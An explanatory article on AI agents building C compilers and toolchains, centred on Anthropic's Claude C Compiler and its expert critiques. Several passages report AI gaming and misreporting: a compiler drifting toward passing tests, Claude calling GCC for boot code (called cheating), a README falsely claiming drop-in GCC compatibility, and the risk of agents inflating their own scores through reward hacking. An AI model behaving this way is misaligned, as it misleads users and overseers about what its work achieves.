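# How far AI systems can build compilers and similar systems software, with and without expert supervision

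## What makes a compiler hard to build, and what can an expert contribute?

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Nearly all other software depends on compilers, including operating systems, browsers and databases, which programmers write mostly in languages such as C, C++ and Rust. An error in a compiler can therefore make a correctly written program behave incorrectly. Compilers are part of systems software, the software that other programs rely on, along with operating systems and the assemblers and linkers that turn a compiler's output into a program that can run. Students often write a small compiler in a university course, but a compiler that anyone can trust with any program takes much more work. GCC and Clang, the best-known open-source compilers for C, have been developed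 over many years by many contributors.

In 2026 AI systems started to produce compilers and similar systems software, such as Anthropic's C compiler, which can build the Linux kernel. People gave these projects very different amounts of help, and some of it is easy to miss because it never appears in the code. Judging that help takes some knowledge of what a compiler does and how it can fail.

### One function on its way through a compiler

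Here is a small C function:

```c
int same(int x) {
    int y = x * 2;
    return y / 2;
}
```

The example code doubles a whole number and then halves the result. A programmer would have no reason to write this, but similar code often appears inside a compiler after it pastes the body of one function into another. The forms below are from Clang, which is built on LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler parts.

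A preprocessor first pastes in shared header files and expands abbreviations, of which this function has none. The lexer then splits the characters into twenty tokens, the words and punctuation marks of the language, such as `int`, `same` and `(`. The parser arranges the tokens in a tree. The function is at the top, and below it are a declaration of `y`, whose value is a multiplication, and a return statement, whose value is a division. Clang also checks the code's meaning during this step. If the function used a variable it never declared, Clang would stop here with an error message, as the Higher School of Economics lecture *Compiler Infrastructure Clang/LLVM* demonstrates.

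From the tree Clang produces an intermediate representation (IR), the form that a program has inside the compiler, between source code and machine code. Without a few details, it looks like this:

```
%x.addr = alloca i32
%y = alloca i32
store i32 %x, ptr %x.addr
%0 = load i32, ptr %x.addr
%mul = mul nsw i32 %0, 2
store i32 %mul, ptr %y
%1 = load i32, ptr %y
%div = sdiv i32 %1, 2
ret i32 %div
```

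Each `i32` is a 32-bit integer, and each `alloca` reserves a place in memory. The code is clumsy because `x` and `y` don't need to be stored in memory. *How Clang Compiles a Function*, a line-by-line commentary on such output, explains that a later stage, optimization, is responsible for noticing this. `nsw` stands for "no signed wrap" and records a rule of C about signed integers that grow too large.

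The optimizer consists of passes, each of which reads the IR and tries to improve it. One pass removes the detour through memory. Another looks for patterns that have a simpler equivalent. Chris Lattner, in *LLVM*, a book chapter on the toolkit's design, gives the most basic ones: X−X becomes 0, X−0 becomes X, and (X×2)−X becomes X. A rule of the same sort cancels the doubling against the halving, and one line remains:

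```
ret i32 %x
```

No single rule of this kind is difficult, but there are a great many of them, and they act on one another's results. *A deep dive into Clang's source file compilation*, on maskray.me, counts changes made when LLVM optimizes the database SQLite, which has 1,051 functions. The pass that does this pattern matching changed the code 2,136 times, and the pass that simplifies branches changed it 2,287 times.

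Code generation comes next. The compiler picks instructions that the target processor has, decides which registers (the processor's few built-in storage slots) hold which values, and puts the instructions in order. On an ordinary PC running Linux the argument arrives in one register and the result leaves in another, so a copy and a return are enough:

```
movl %edi, %eax
retq
```

The assembler turns these two lines into three bytes, `89 f8 c3`, and stores them in an object file. The linker then combines all object files, new and existing, into an executable file, as the GCC manual describes. The compiler, assembler and linker together make up a toolchain. Clang has its own assembler but uses a separate linker. A new compiler can borrow both tools from an existing toolchain, so an AI system that is reported to have written a compiler may not have written an assembler or a linker.

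### Why a wrong program is worse than no program

Suppose the programmer declares `x` and `y` as `unsigned`, which in C means that they hold no negative numbers and that arithmetic wraps around, like a car's odometer. Doubling 2,147,483,648 now gives 0, and half of 0 is 0. If the compiler still shortens the function to "return x", the function returns 2,147,483,648 instead. The compiler reports no error, and the function gives the right answer for every input below 2,147,483,648 but the wrong answer for the other half of all possible inputs.

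Such an error is a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently turns a correct program into a wrong one. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) defines this precisely. Let P(x) be the set of results that the source program may produce on input x, and T(x) the set that the compiled program may produce. The compilation is correct for x if T(x) ⊆ P(x), meaning that the compiled program can produce only results that the source program could also produce. The paper also distinguishes the fault inside the compiler from the failure that a user sees. A fault can also make the compiler crash, or it can affect only code that a later pass discards. It may therefore do no harm for years, until somebody compiles a program that is structured slightly differently.

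*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) ranks the failures of XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning programs, by how hard they are to catch. Crashes during compilation are the easiest, because the error report points to the offending pass. Crashes of the compiled program are harder, and the hardest are silent miscompilations, where the program runs to the end but returns corrupted numbers. These still get through XLA's test suite, which has more than 40,000 unit tests that expand into nearly 200,000 test cases and well over a million executions per run.

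InfoQ (2025) reported that one of them, a latent bug in XLA, affected requests to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025. Two unrelated faults degraded Claude's answers in the same period. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that the first complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

Old compilers have these bugs too. *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) describes a short program that should have exited with code 2 but exited with 1, because GCC treated two pointers to the same variable as if they pointed to different ones. The bug affected GCC versions from 4.4 to the development version at the time. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports that between July 2024 and September 2026, LLVM developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly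 affect Rust code.

### Undefined behavior

In the original function, which uses a signed `int`, doubling 1,500,000,000 gives a number too large for a 32-bit signed integer. Why is Clang still allowed to return 1,500,000,000?

C gives signed overflow no meaning. It is undefined behavior, an operation for which the language permits any result, as are dividing by zero and reading past the end of an array. In the notation above, P(x) then contains everything, so no output can be wrong. *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011) explains that the designers of C wanted speed. If signed numbers could wrap around, a loop that counts from 0 up to and including N might never end. Because overflow is undefined, the compiler can assume that the loop runs exactly N+1 times, which makes a range of loop optimizations possible.

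The results can surprise experienced programmers. The second post in the series, *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #2/3* (2011), shows a function that checks for overflow by testing whether `size > size+1`. A compiler may delete the test because it can never be true without overflow, and deleting it can open a security hole. Another function reads through a pointer and then checks whether the pointer is null. Whether the compiler keeps that check depends on which of two passes runs first, and both outcomes are legal.

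This requires a great deal of bookkeeping from compiler writers. A mark such as `nsw` (no signed wrap) permits certain rewrites, and every pass has to ensure that the mark remains correct. Tan and colleagues describe a case in which LLVM's own pattern-matching pass failed to do this. It rewrote a negation but kept an `nsw` mark that no longer held, which made a comparison false for the single value −128.

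When a C program behaves differently under two compilers, the cause may be undefined behavior in the program rather than a compiler bug. Testers have no reliable way to establish that a large body of C code is free of undefined behavior.

### Passing the tests and being mature

Users can rely on a mature compiler to handle arbitrary programs, not just the finite set in its tests. A mature compiler also produces fast code, gives helpful error messages, supports debuggers, and has people who continue to maintain it. Several of these requirements affect the whole design. For example, a debugger can show which source line is running only if that information survives every pass of the optimizer. An older design can make this awkward. As of version 4.5, GCC's code generator had to go back to the source-level tree to produce this information.

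Unlike most applications, compilers cannot tolerate bugs, Lattner (2026) wrote in *The Claude C Compiler*, a review of Anthropic's project. Lattner, an engineer who has spent much of his career on compilers, called the result a "competent textbook implementation" and thought some of its design choices showed a drift towards passing tests at the expense of general solutions. Such weaknesses stay hidden as long as the tests do not change.

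### Three ways to tell right from wrong

Any check that decides whether a program's output is right is an oracle. Compiler builders use three kinds.

- Expected output: somebody writes down the right answer in advance. Example: `same(21)` must return 21.
- Differential: two implementations process the same input, and the tester compares the results. Example: build a program with GCC and with the new compiler, run both versions and see whether they print the same text.
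- Fixed point: the compiler compiles its own source code repeatedly, until the result should stop changing. Example: GCC's second and third builds of itself must match.

GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its build documentation, describes building the compiler in three rounds. An existing compiler builds GCC, the new GCC builds GCC again, and that second GCC builds it once more. The last two builds come from the same source code, so their object files should be identical regardless of how the first compiler worked.

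Each oracle misses some kinds of bugs. Expected outputs cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and Cano and colleagues observe that compiler engineers mainly test the corner cases they anticipate when they write a pass. A differential test needs a second implementation that is right where the first is wrong. Its test programs must also avoid undefined behavior, which can cause false alarms. Cano and colleagues' agents had to correct the test generator to filter these out. The fixed point exercises only the parts of the language that the compiler's own source code uses, so a compiler written without fractions could reproduce itself perfectly and get every fraction wrong. Machine-checked proofs can close some of these gaps.

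### Agents, and the people around them

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it stops or someone stops it. The harness is the software around the model that starts it, gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. A compiler written by an agent is an ordinary program that runs without any AI. A language model can also do the translation itself, but then each output needs its own check. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, covers this second approach.

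People build their knowledge of what goes wrong into the harnesses they write. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of the text it can hold at once, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that such assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

Beyond the harness, the help that a person gives an agent can range from almost nothing to most of the work:

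1. A goal alone, such as "write a C compiler".
2. A specification, for instance the C standard or the manual of a processor.
3. Tests and reference programs, which let the agent find out whether its work is right.
4. Design decisions and triage of failures. Somebody chooses the IR, divides the system into parts, and says which failures matter and which come from a bad test.
5. Review of every change before it goes in.
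6. Code written by hand.

The fourth rung is easy to underrate because a poor design can pass tests for a long time. Lattner's chapter on LLVM attributes GCC's hardest problems to its early architecture, in which the stages directly accessed one another's data. A clean IR helps only later, when the compiler has to support a second language or processor. Without a clean IR, M languages and N processors require M×N compilers.

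Google's work on XLA is an example of the fifth. Swarms of agents write stress tests, reproduce failures and draft fixes. A human author steers them towards targets and sorts out the complicated findings, and a maintainer must approve each change before it lands. The agents also follow written rules, such as to fix root causes and never disable tests.

The ladder ranks projects by how directly people work on the code, which is a poor measure of how much expertise went into them. Each case in a good test suite reflects an engineer's knowledge of a likely mistake and the correct result. An agent can use such a suite in an autonomous run, with no human intervention between the first instruction and the final result and no one reading its code, yet still depend heavily on the engineers who wrote the tests. Likewise, an agent that can repeatedly compare its output with GCC's depends on the experts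 who took decades to get GCC right. Showing that no human reviewed the code is therefore little evidence that no expert was needed.

### Building, porting and extending

How much help an agent needs also depends on the job. Anyone building a compiler from scratch can choose its structure and has no existing users to accommodate. C also has unusually good reference material, with a written standard, other compilers to compare against, and the source code of GCC and LLVM, which Lattner assumes was in Claude's training data. A new language has none of this, and Lattner notes that there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist yet.

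A port is a rewrite of an existing program in another language that is meant to keep its behavior. The old program defines almost everything the new one should do, and it can serve as the reference for differential tests from the first day. Lattner counts rewrites and translations among the mechanical work that AI systems are unusually good at. The remaining difficulties are the program's size and undocumented behavior that some users rely on.

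Extending a mature compiler may take only a few dozen lines of code, but they have to work with everything already there. A new LLVM pass receives code that dozens of other passes have reshaped, and dozens more process its output. The pass must not slow the compiler down much or break existing tests, and the maintainers have to want it. Even a correct optimization can break users' programs by exposing undefined behavior that had been harmless. Code that ran for years then stops working after an upgrade, and users tend to blame the compiler. Tests can't settle whether the gain in speed is worth this, so the maintainers have to decide.

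## What did it take for agents to write a C compiler that builds Linux?

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler in Rust from scratch. He described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published on February 5. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler, Claude's C Compiler (CCC), has about 100,000 lines of code and can build a Linux 6.9 kernel that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V.

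Carlini had given the task to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world program.

### The loop, the locks and the roles

Coding agents normally finish part of a long job, then stop and wait for a person to respond. Carlini's harness avoids this with a script of a few lines that restarts Claude with the same instructions every time a session ends. The instructions describe the goal and tell the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect. The loop is designed to run forever, but one agent ended its own by accidentally killing the shell that ran it.

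Each agent works in its own container, an isolated environment with a private copy of the code. The agents share their work through git, a program that records changes to code and merges changes from different contributors. Git also keeps them from doing the same job twice:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`.
2. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts only one of the claims, and the other agent has to pick something else.
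3. The agent does the work, merges in what the others have changed in the meantime, uploads its own changes and deletes the text file.
4. The loop starts a new session in a fresh container.

The agents had no lead agent and no other way to communicate with each other. Most of the time, an agent took the "next most obvious" problem. Each session started with no memory of the last one, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed READMEs and progress notes for later sessions. An agent stuck on a bug often left a list of the approaches that had failed.

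A few agents had standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, which language models tend to write. Another made the compiler itself faster, and a third worked on the speed of the programs it produces. A fourth handled documentation. A fifth criticized the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer and restructured the code, so the code did get a kind of review from Claude.

### GCC as the answer key

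With hundreds of separate tests, the 16 agents could each work on a different failure. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent moved on to getting CCC to compile an open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. This division of work failed on the Linux kernel, because building its thousands of files amounted to a single test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents got no further than one would have.

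Carlini solved this with an existing compiler, GCC. C compilers translate one file at a time, and a linker can combine object files from different compilers if those compilers follow the same conventions, such as how functions pass arguments. GCC can therefore compile some of the kernel's files and CCC the rest.

1. The harness picks a random minority of the kernel's files for CCC and compiles all the others with GCC.
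2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault is not in CCC's share.
3. If it fails, the harness hands some of CCC's files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the suspects.
4. The agent fixes the bug behind the failure and starts over with other files.

Suppose the kernel has 2,844 C files, the number in one common x86 configuration, and CCC gets exactly one of them wrong. Halving the set of files that could be at fault with each build finds the bad one in at most 12 builds. All 16 agents can work at once because each starts from a different random selection of files and so usually finds a different bug.

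Some faults appeared only when CCC compiled both files in a particular pair, and disappeared when GCC compiled either one. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case step by step until only those needed for the failure remain.

The agents did not find this solution themselves. It also requires a finished compiler that already handles every file in the kernel, including the many places where Linux uses GCC's extensions to C.

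### How much of this was Carlini's work?

Claude wrote all of the code in Anthropic's public compiler repository, *CCC*, and all of the documentation except one paragraph of the README, which a human wrote. According to that paragraph, the human wrote tests for Claude to pass but never debugged with it interactively or gave it feedback on code quality.

Most of Carlini's effort went into the surroundings:

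- A short brief. It asked for an optimizing compiler with no dependencies that is compatible with GCC, can build Linux and supports several processors. It also called for an IR in static single assignment (SSA) form, in which each variable receives a value exactly once, so that a pass can easily see where a value comes from. Carlini says the brief did not go into how to do any of this.
- Existing compiler test suites, plus build scripts and checks for open-source programs.
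- New tests, which Carlini designed after watching what the agents got wrong.
- Continuous integration, a system that runs the tests on every change. Carlini added it near the end, when new features had started to break old ones.
- Test output that suits a language model. A run prints a few lines at most and puts the word ERROR on the same line as the reason, so that a text search finds it.
- A fast mode that runs 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude has no sense of time and will happily spend hours on testing. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it notices when something breaks, and the samples differ between agents, so together they cover everything.
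- The GCC method and the division of roles.

On the previous section's ladder of help, the agents received a goal, a great many tests, a few design decisions and some triage, but no human reviewed or wrote any of the code. Single sessions ran without intervention, but the full two weeks were not autonomous, since Carlini watched throughout and kept changing the tests. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* makes the same qualification in its headline and quotes a reader who pointed out that an engineer had to redesign tests and find workarounds whenever the agents got stuck.

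Others suspect that there was more help than this. Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence commentary on the C standard, noted that Anthropic released the code but not the prompts. In *An LLM generated C compiler* (2026), he guesses that the prompts contain many detailed instructions from somebody who knows compilers well. His longer analysis, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), gives some reasons. Each of the 32 source directories has a README, 560 lines long on average, and these look to him like edited prompts. He also calculates that if a model gets each file right with a probability of 90%, the chance that all 351 files are right at once is about one in 10^16. For a phase of 11 files the chance is 31%, so Jones thinks somebody must have divided the compiler into phases and specified how they connect.

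Neither reason is strong. Carlini had told the agents to write extensive READMEs, which is enough to explain why the files exist. The calculation assumes that a wrong file stays wrong unless someone regenerates the whole set, but the agents had nearly 2,000 sessions in which to repair files one at a time. Carlini's account is more plausible, but we would need to see the prompts to be sure.

Carlini's background, as far as the post describes it, is in security testing. If the account is right, the agents needed existing test suites, GCC and someone who was good at testing, but not a compiler engineer to tell them how to build a compiler.

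### Results, and the limits of Opus 4.6

CCC passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests. It could compile QEMU, FFmpeg, SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and compile and run the game Doom. According to Anthropic's README, PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests when compiled with a later version of CCC, and that version also builds more than 150 additional projects.

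Carlini reported that CCC's assembler and linker were still buggy in February 2026, so the demonstration video used GCC's instead. The video therefore showed what the compiler proper could do, but not the rest of the toolchain. In *TinyMonOS* (2026), a later project, an agent wrote all of these tools. By the time of the README quoted above, CCC used its own assembler and linker by default.

The boot code was harder. An x86 PC starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. CCC could produce correct code for this mode, but its output was more than 60 kilobytes. Claude got around this by calling GCC for that part, which Carlini described as cheating. The problem doesn't arise on ARM or RISC-V.

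Programs compiled by CCC with every optimization on also ran less efficiently than those compiled by GCC with every optimization off. Carlini judged the compiler's own Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

CCC's most telling limit was how hard it became to improve. When Carlini tried to fix its other limitations, new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked, despite all the tests. Carlini concluded in February 2026 that CCC had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do, but a different model soon did better on the same code.

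The README also lists smaller gaps, one of which is a known source of miscompilations. C programmers mark a variable `_Atomic` when several threads may change it at the same time. CCC accepts the mark but ignores it, so a program that relies on it will compile without an error or warning and may occasionally lose an update. CCC also silently ignores any command-line option it doesn't recognize. Elsewhere in the README, Claude describes CCC as a drop-in replacement for GCC, which Carlini's post contradicts. The README's human-written paragraph warns that the documentation may be wrong and recommends that nobody use the code.

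### What outsiders measured

The first entry in CCC's public bug tracker was titled "Hello world does not compile". On a fresh Fedora or Ubuntu system, CCC failed on the example from its own README because it could not find `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`, two header files that belong to the compiler rather than the system's C library. The entry drew more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test from February 8, tried to build Linux with CCC. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without errors, but linking failed with 40,784 undefined references because CCC had produced faulty entries for two special tables that the kernel uses. The set-up differed from Anthropic's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Anthropic's demonstration relied on GCC's assembler and linker. The independent test used GCC only for the 16-bit code and for files already written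 in assembly language, so CCC's own assembler probably handled the rest.

With SQLite the test got further. CCC's version gave the same query results as GCC's and passed all five crash tests. The cost was speed:

| | GCC, optimization off | GCC, `-O2` | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compile SQLite | 65 s | 7 min 23 s | 87 s |
| Size of the program | 1.55 MB | 1.40 MB | 4.27 MB |
| Time to run the benchmark | 10.3 s | 6.1 s | 2 h 6 min |

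In the last row, SQLite compiled with CCC is 737 times slower than SQLite compiled with GCC without optimization. That figure is misleading because one of the benchmark's 42 operations took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total time. Without that operation, the CCC version would have been roughly ten times slower.

That one operation looks for rows whose value does not occur in a second table. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the delay to a billion passes through a loop, each around four times slower than in GCC's version, with a further factor of two or three because the larger program no longer fits in the processor's fast memory. Together, those factors would make the query at most 12 times slower, but it was 158,129 times slower. GCC's version answered the query in 0.047 seconds, which is far too short for a billion passes, so the two programs must have searched in different ways. A miscompilation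 that makes SQLite search more slowly but still return the right answer could explain this. The test did not check for one, but if it happened, "functionally correct" is too generous.

The ordinary slowdown occurs because CCC keeps almost every variable in memory and moves values through a single register. On a small program with 32 variables that specifically tests this weakness, CCC's compiled code ran 4.2 times slower than GCC's unoptimized code and 42 times slower than its optimized code. The `-O2` option had no effect because CCC runs the same 15 passes at every setting. The compiled programs also lacked the function names and stack records that a debugger needs.

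### What compiler experts found in the code

Lattner called CCC a "competent textbook implementation" overall. He read the repository's history and found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, much of which resembles LLVM, including the names of instructions and passes. The complaint that CCC had become too tailored to its tests rested on three examples from Lattner. First, the code generators are poorly organized, and the optimizer reads assembly text back in instead of working on an IR. Second, the parser recovers badly from errors and gets some corner cases wrong. Third, CCC appears to hard-code what its tests need instead of reading the system's header files.

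The remark about the optimizer can only apply to the last stage, because CCC does run its 15 passes on an IR. The objection is serious at that stage. An IR records where each value comes from, but assembly text only lists instructions that mention registers, so a pass over it has to determine whether a register still holds the same value.

The point about header files needs correcting, at least for the version Anthropic first released. CCC did read the system's `stdio.h`, since the "Hello world" error arose at line 34 of that file. It failed because it couldn't find the headers that a compiler has to supply itself. Lattner's broader suspicion still fits, since CCC evidently worked on the machine where Claude developed it and failed on a fresh one.

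Jones tested CCC on examples from the commentary on the C standard, which are full of rarely used features. CCC handled correct programs well but missed many violations of the constraints that a compiler must enforce, which appear in 80 clauses of the standard. For example, it allowed arithmetic on whole structures and accepted two declarations of the same name in the same scope. Jones thinks this comes from the training data, since published C code mostly compiles and so contains few such errors.

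The tests may explain it just as well. Each integration test in the repository consists of a C program, the text it should print and its expected exit code. The format has no way to mark a program that the compiler should reject, so an agent working only to pass these tests gains nothing by adding an error message.

Jones also looked at common subexpression elimination, an optimization that computes a repeated expression once and reuses the result. The compiler has code for it, but in a few small tests the machine code still repeated the computation. Tests that compare printed output cannot catch this either, because the output is the same with or without the optimization. Someone who knows what the machine code should look like has to check it.

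John Regehr, whose research group created Csmith and YARPGen, two fuzzers that generate random C programs to test compilers, examined CCC most thoroughly. According to an earlier report in CCC's bug tracker, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen in a loop. A tool cut each program that CCC miscompiled down to a few lines, and Regehr gave the result to another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. Regehr, who does not program in Rust, gave no other guidance, but the model could compare CCC with GCC and LLVM.

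After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and none of about 200,000 Csmith programs. One attempted fix went badly wrong because the shortened program contained undefined behavior and there was no bug to fix. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

According to the model's own summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs concern the size or sign of integers. For example, CCC computed `-8u` as −8 instead of 4,294,967,288. The other bug is the kind one would expect from Lattner's criticism. A pass over x86 instructions merged a comparison with a later jump without accounting for the possibility that the register might have changed in between.

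Regehr considers these beginner's mistakes, typical of somebody who has not read the C standard closely, and thinks a serious compiler would not contain them. Production compilers mostly fail in the difficult parts of their optimizers. At least seven of CCC's 11 bugs were also in optimization passes, but the errors themselves were basic. Regehr concluded that for people who work on production compilers, CCC "isn't even a useful prototype".

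Lattner predicted that CCC would not generalize well beyond its tests. Regehr's experiment shows that this was too pessimistic for the part of C that the fuzzers generate. If CCC's design had been fitted entirely to its tests, 11 small repairs could not have made it handle hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar programs. Lattner's criticism still stands for error messages, header files and the speed of the compiled programs, which the fuzzers don't test. Regehr's result also weakens Carlini's observation that repairs kept breaking other things. A different model made the 11 repairs within a month of the release, and the fuzzers found no new bugs caused by them. But those repairs were small, while Carlini had been attempting larger changes, such as a new code generator.

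### Was it a clean-room implementation?

Carlini called CCC a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while it worked. The software industry usually uses the term more strictly, to mean that engineers who have never seen the original program write a new one from a description of what it does, which protects them against accusations of copying. Claude had very probably seen GCC and LLVM during training.

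Lattner goes further and writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". Lattner doesn't criticize Claude for this, having learned from GCC when building Clang, but also mentions observers who found that parts of CCC closely resemble existing code, including standard headers. Jones also suspected copying, but searched for a selection of CCC's comments elsewhere and found no match. This is weak evidence against copying, since a translation into another language can easily come with new comments. Regehr did not know of a C compiler in Rust that a model could have learned from, but thought models are very good at carrying ideas from one language to another.

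Lattner thinks the law has not yet caught up with the question of whether any of this infringes a license. For judging what the agents can do, their access to the design matters more than whether they copied lines. InfoQ quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who objects to the popular comparison between Claude's two weeks and GCC's 37 years. GCC worked in 1987, for the C of that time, and its developers spent the following decades keeping up with new languages, processors and optimizations, all of which CCC could draw on from the start.

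### Have later models done better?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Linux experiment using Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models or OpenAI's GPT-6. Carlini found the limits of Opus 4.6 ten months ago, and there is no good reason to assume that current models share them. There are, however, some related projects.

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the project closest to CCC, *jcc*, which agents built with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Like CCC, it is a C compiler written from scratch in Rust. Carlini's agents worked side by side, but these formed a hierarchy up to five levels deep. Manager agents divided the work by directory, and each change had to pass tests and a review by the agent above before it was accepted. The agents wrote 219,676 lines of Rust in 123 hours and 1,019 sessions.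 The tokens cost $44.38, about 1/450 of Carlini's bill.

The compiler passed all 220 cases of a common C test suite and could compile SQLite. At first, on 100 Csmith programs, it handled 61 correctly, failed to compile 29 and miscompiled six, while four timed out. After repairs, 93 passed, and the other seven also timed out under Clang. But the agents had made their repairs against those same 100 programs, so this result is weaker evidence than Regehr's overnight runs on new programs. The reported checks also don't include the Linux kernel, which had caused Carlini's agents the most trouble.

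The human operators played a similar role. They wrote the specification, chose the outside test suites, set milestones and started the second of two phases after about a day. They also banned the agents from translating Clang's or LLVM's source code. Within each phase, the agents divided the work, debugged the code and accepted changes on their own.

Huang and colleagues also had agents continue a separate version of *jcc* that the model GLM 5.2 had built. One branch ended up passing all 1,820 cases in a suite of LLVM tests, but it had dropped 50 of the original 1,870. Some of the dropped cases had faulty reference outputs or were for the wrong processor, while others used features the compiler did not support. The testing did have real faults. An audit traced 190 of 275 early failures to the way the test program read a marker at the end of the expected output, so the compiler's output had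 been correct in those cases. Sorting bad tests from bad code takes expertise, and an agent that both writes the compiler and judges the tests could inflate its own score.

An agent can write a compiler against a few tests without fitting it only to those tests. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) examines Axon, a compiler that an agent wrote entirely, under a developer's supervision. The developer checked it on only a small set of benchmarks during development, so the agent might have engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring to pass without doing the task. Rinard found no evidence of this in the compiler or in later automatic repairs.

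Newer models are fast at writing systems code. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Claude Fable 5 wrote the core of a kernel modeled on Windows NT and got it to boot in an emulator, in about the time CCC took to compile the C files of Linux. But that kernel is in Rust, so the model could rely on a mature compiler to build it. The benchmark *SWE-Marathon* (2026) includes a task to write a C compiler and scores agents partly on held-out tests, which Carlini's experiment did not have.

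## How little human guidance has been enough for a complete toolchain?

Claude wrote CCC in Rust, so CCC can't compile itself and depends on a Rust compiler that people built. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether an agent could do without such a dependency. In July 2026 Monperrus started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an empty repository, using the model claude-sonnet-5. Within a week the agent had written a small operating system for x86 PCs, along with the assembler, C compiler and linker that build it.

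Monperrus's November study, *TinyMonOS*, comes with the complete transcript of the session, so anyone can read what the human typed, whereas the prompts used to build CCC are not public.

After Monperrus approved the plan, the agent took 35 minutes to build an operating system with a boot loader, a kernel, a file system, a shell and two small programming languages. The toolchain took 6.2 hours of agent activity.

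### Compiling the compiler three times

The agent wrote its C compiler in C, so another compiler had to compile it the first time. The toolchain was built in three stages, as GCC is. GCC compiled the source code to produce stage 1, stage 1 compiled the same code to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiled it again to produce stage 3. A script then checked that the assembler, compiler and linker from stages 2 and 3 matched byte for byte. Stage 2 then built the operating system without GCC.

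A match shows that the toolchain can translate a real C program, its own 6,430-line source code, well enough for the compiled toolchain to translate that code again. It can't rule out a hidden flaw that each generation passes on to the next. Like any fixed-point check, this one also doesn't test features of C that the toolchain's source code doesn't use.

The agent came across such a feature the day after the bootstrap, while working on a game in which monsters fight. The game picked a monster's move by dividing a random number by the number of moves and keeping the remainder. The agent's compiler could calculate remainders only for signed numbers. If the random number is 3,000,000,000 and there are three moves, the remainder should be 0. As a signed 32-bit number, the same bits mean −1,294,967,296, which leaves a remainder of −1, so the program looks for a move before the start of the list.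 The game produced a garbage name and an absurd amount of damage. Ten of the 11 bugs that Regehr's fuzzing exposed in CCC also concerned the size or sign of integers.

The comparison script passed both times the agent ran it. The bootstrap had already been useful, because compiling the toolchain required C features that the kernel had not, such as functions with a variable number of arguments.

### What the human typed

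Monperrus wrote 28 prompts. Fourteen were go-aheads of three words or fewer, such as "proceed", because the agent stopped after every phase of the toolchain to report and wait. A script like Carlini's could have sent these, so they barely count as guidance. Five prompts set a new direction, and most of the others were for side tasks, such as recording a video of the screen.

Only two prompts had technical content of their own. In one, Monperrus reported that nothing appeared on the screen when he typed. In the other, he asked whether the toolchain needed a replacement for objcopy, a tool that converts object files into other formats. It didn't, because the agent's linker could write the kernel image directly, and this removed a phase from the plan.

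The agent also asked multiple-choice questions and marked the answer it recommended. Monperrus answered eight of them and followed the recommendation in seven. Some of the questions were about design decisions, such as whether the operating system should run several tasks at once. The agent also recommended the byte-for-byte comparison, when it asked how strictly to verify that the compiler was self-hosting.

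The agent had recommended using an existing assembler and linker, and Monperrus agreed, but about four hours later he asked for a complete toolchain and added, "The CC should compile the other tools and be self-hosted of course." This was probably the most valuable sentence in the session. Asking for self-hosting takes some knowledge of compilers, and the request committed the agent to a demanding test that needs no human to judge the result.

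The agent received a goal and a handful of design decisions. It had less help than Carlini's agents because it wrote its own tests, while a human had collected and written tests for Carlini's. It did have expert-written tools to compare against. It first rewrote the kernel in the simpler C that its own compiler would accept and compiled it with GCC, so that any test failure at that stage came from the rewrite rather than the new compiler. It also checked its linker's output against objcopy's, byte for byte.

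Nobody has repeated the session with someone who knows nothing about compilers, so it is unknown whether a novice could have got the same result. Accepting recommended answers takes no expertise, but noticing that objcopy was unnecessary does.

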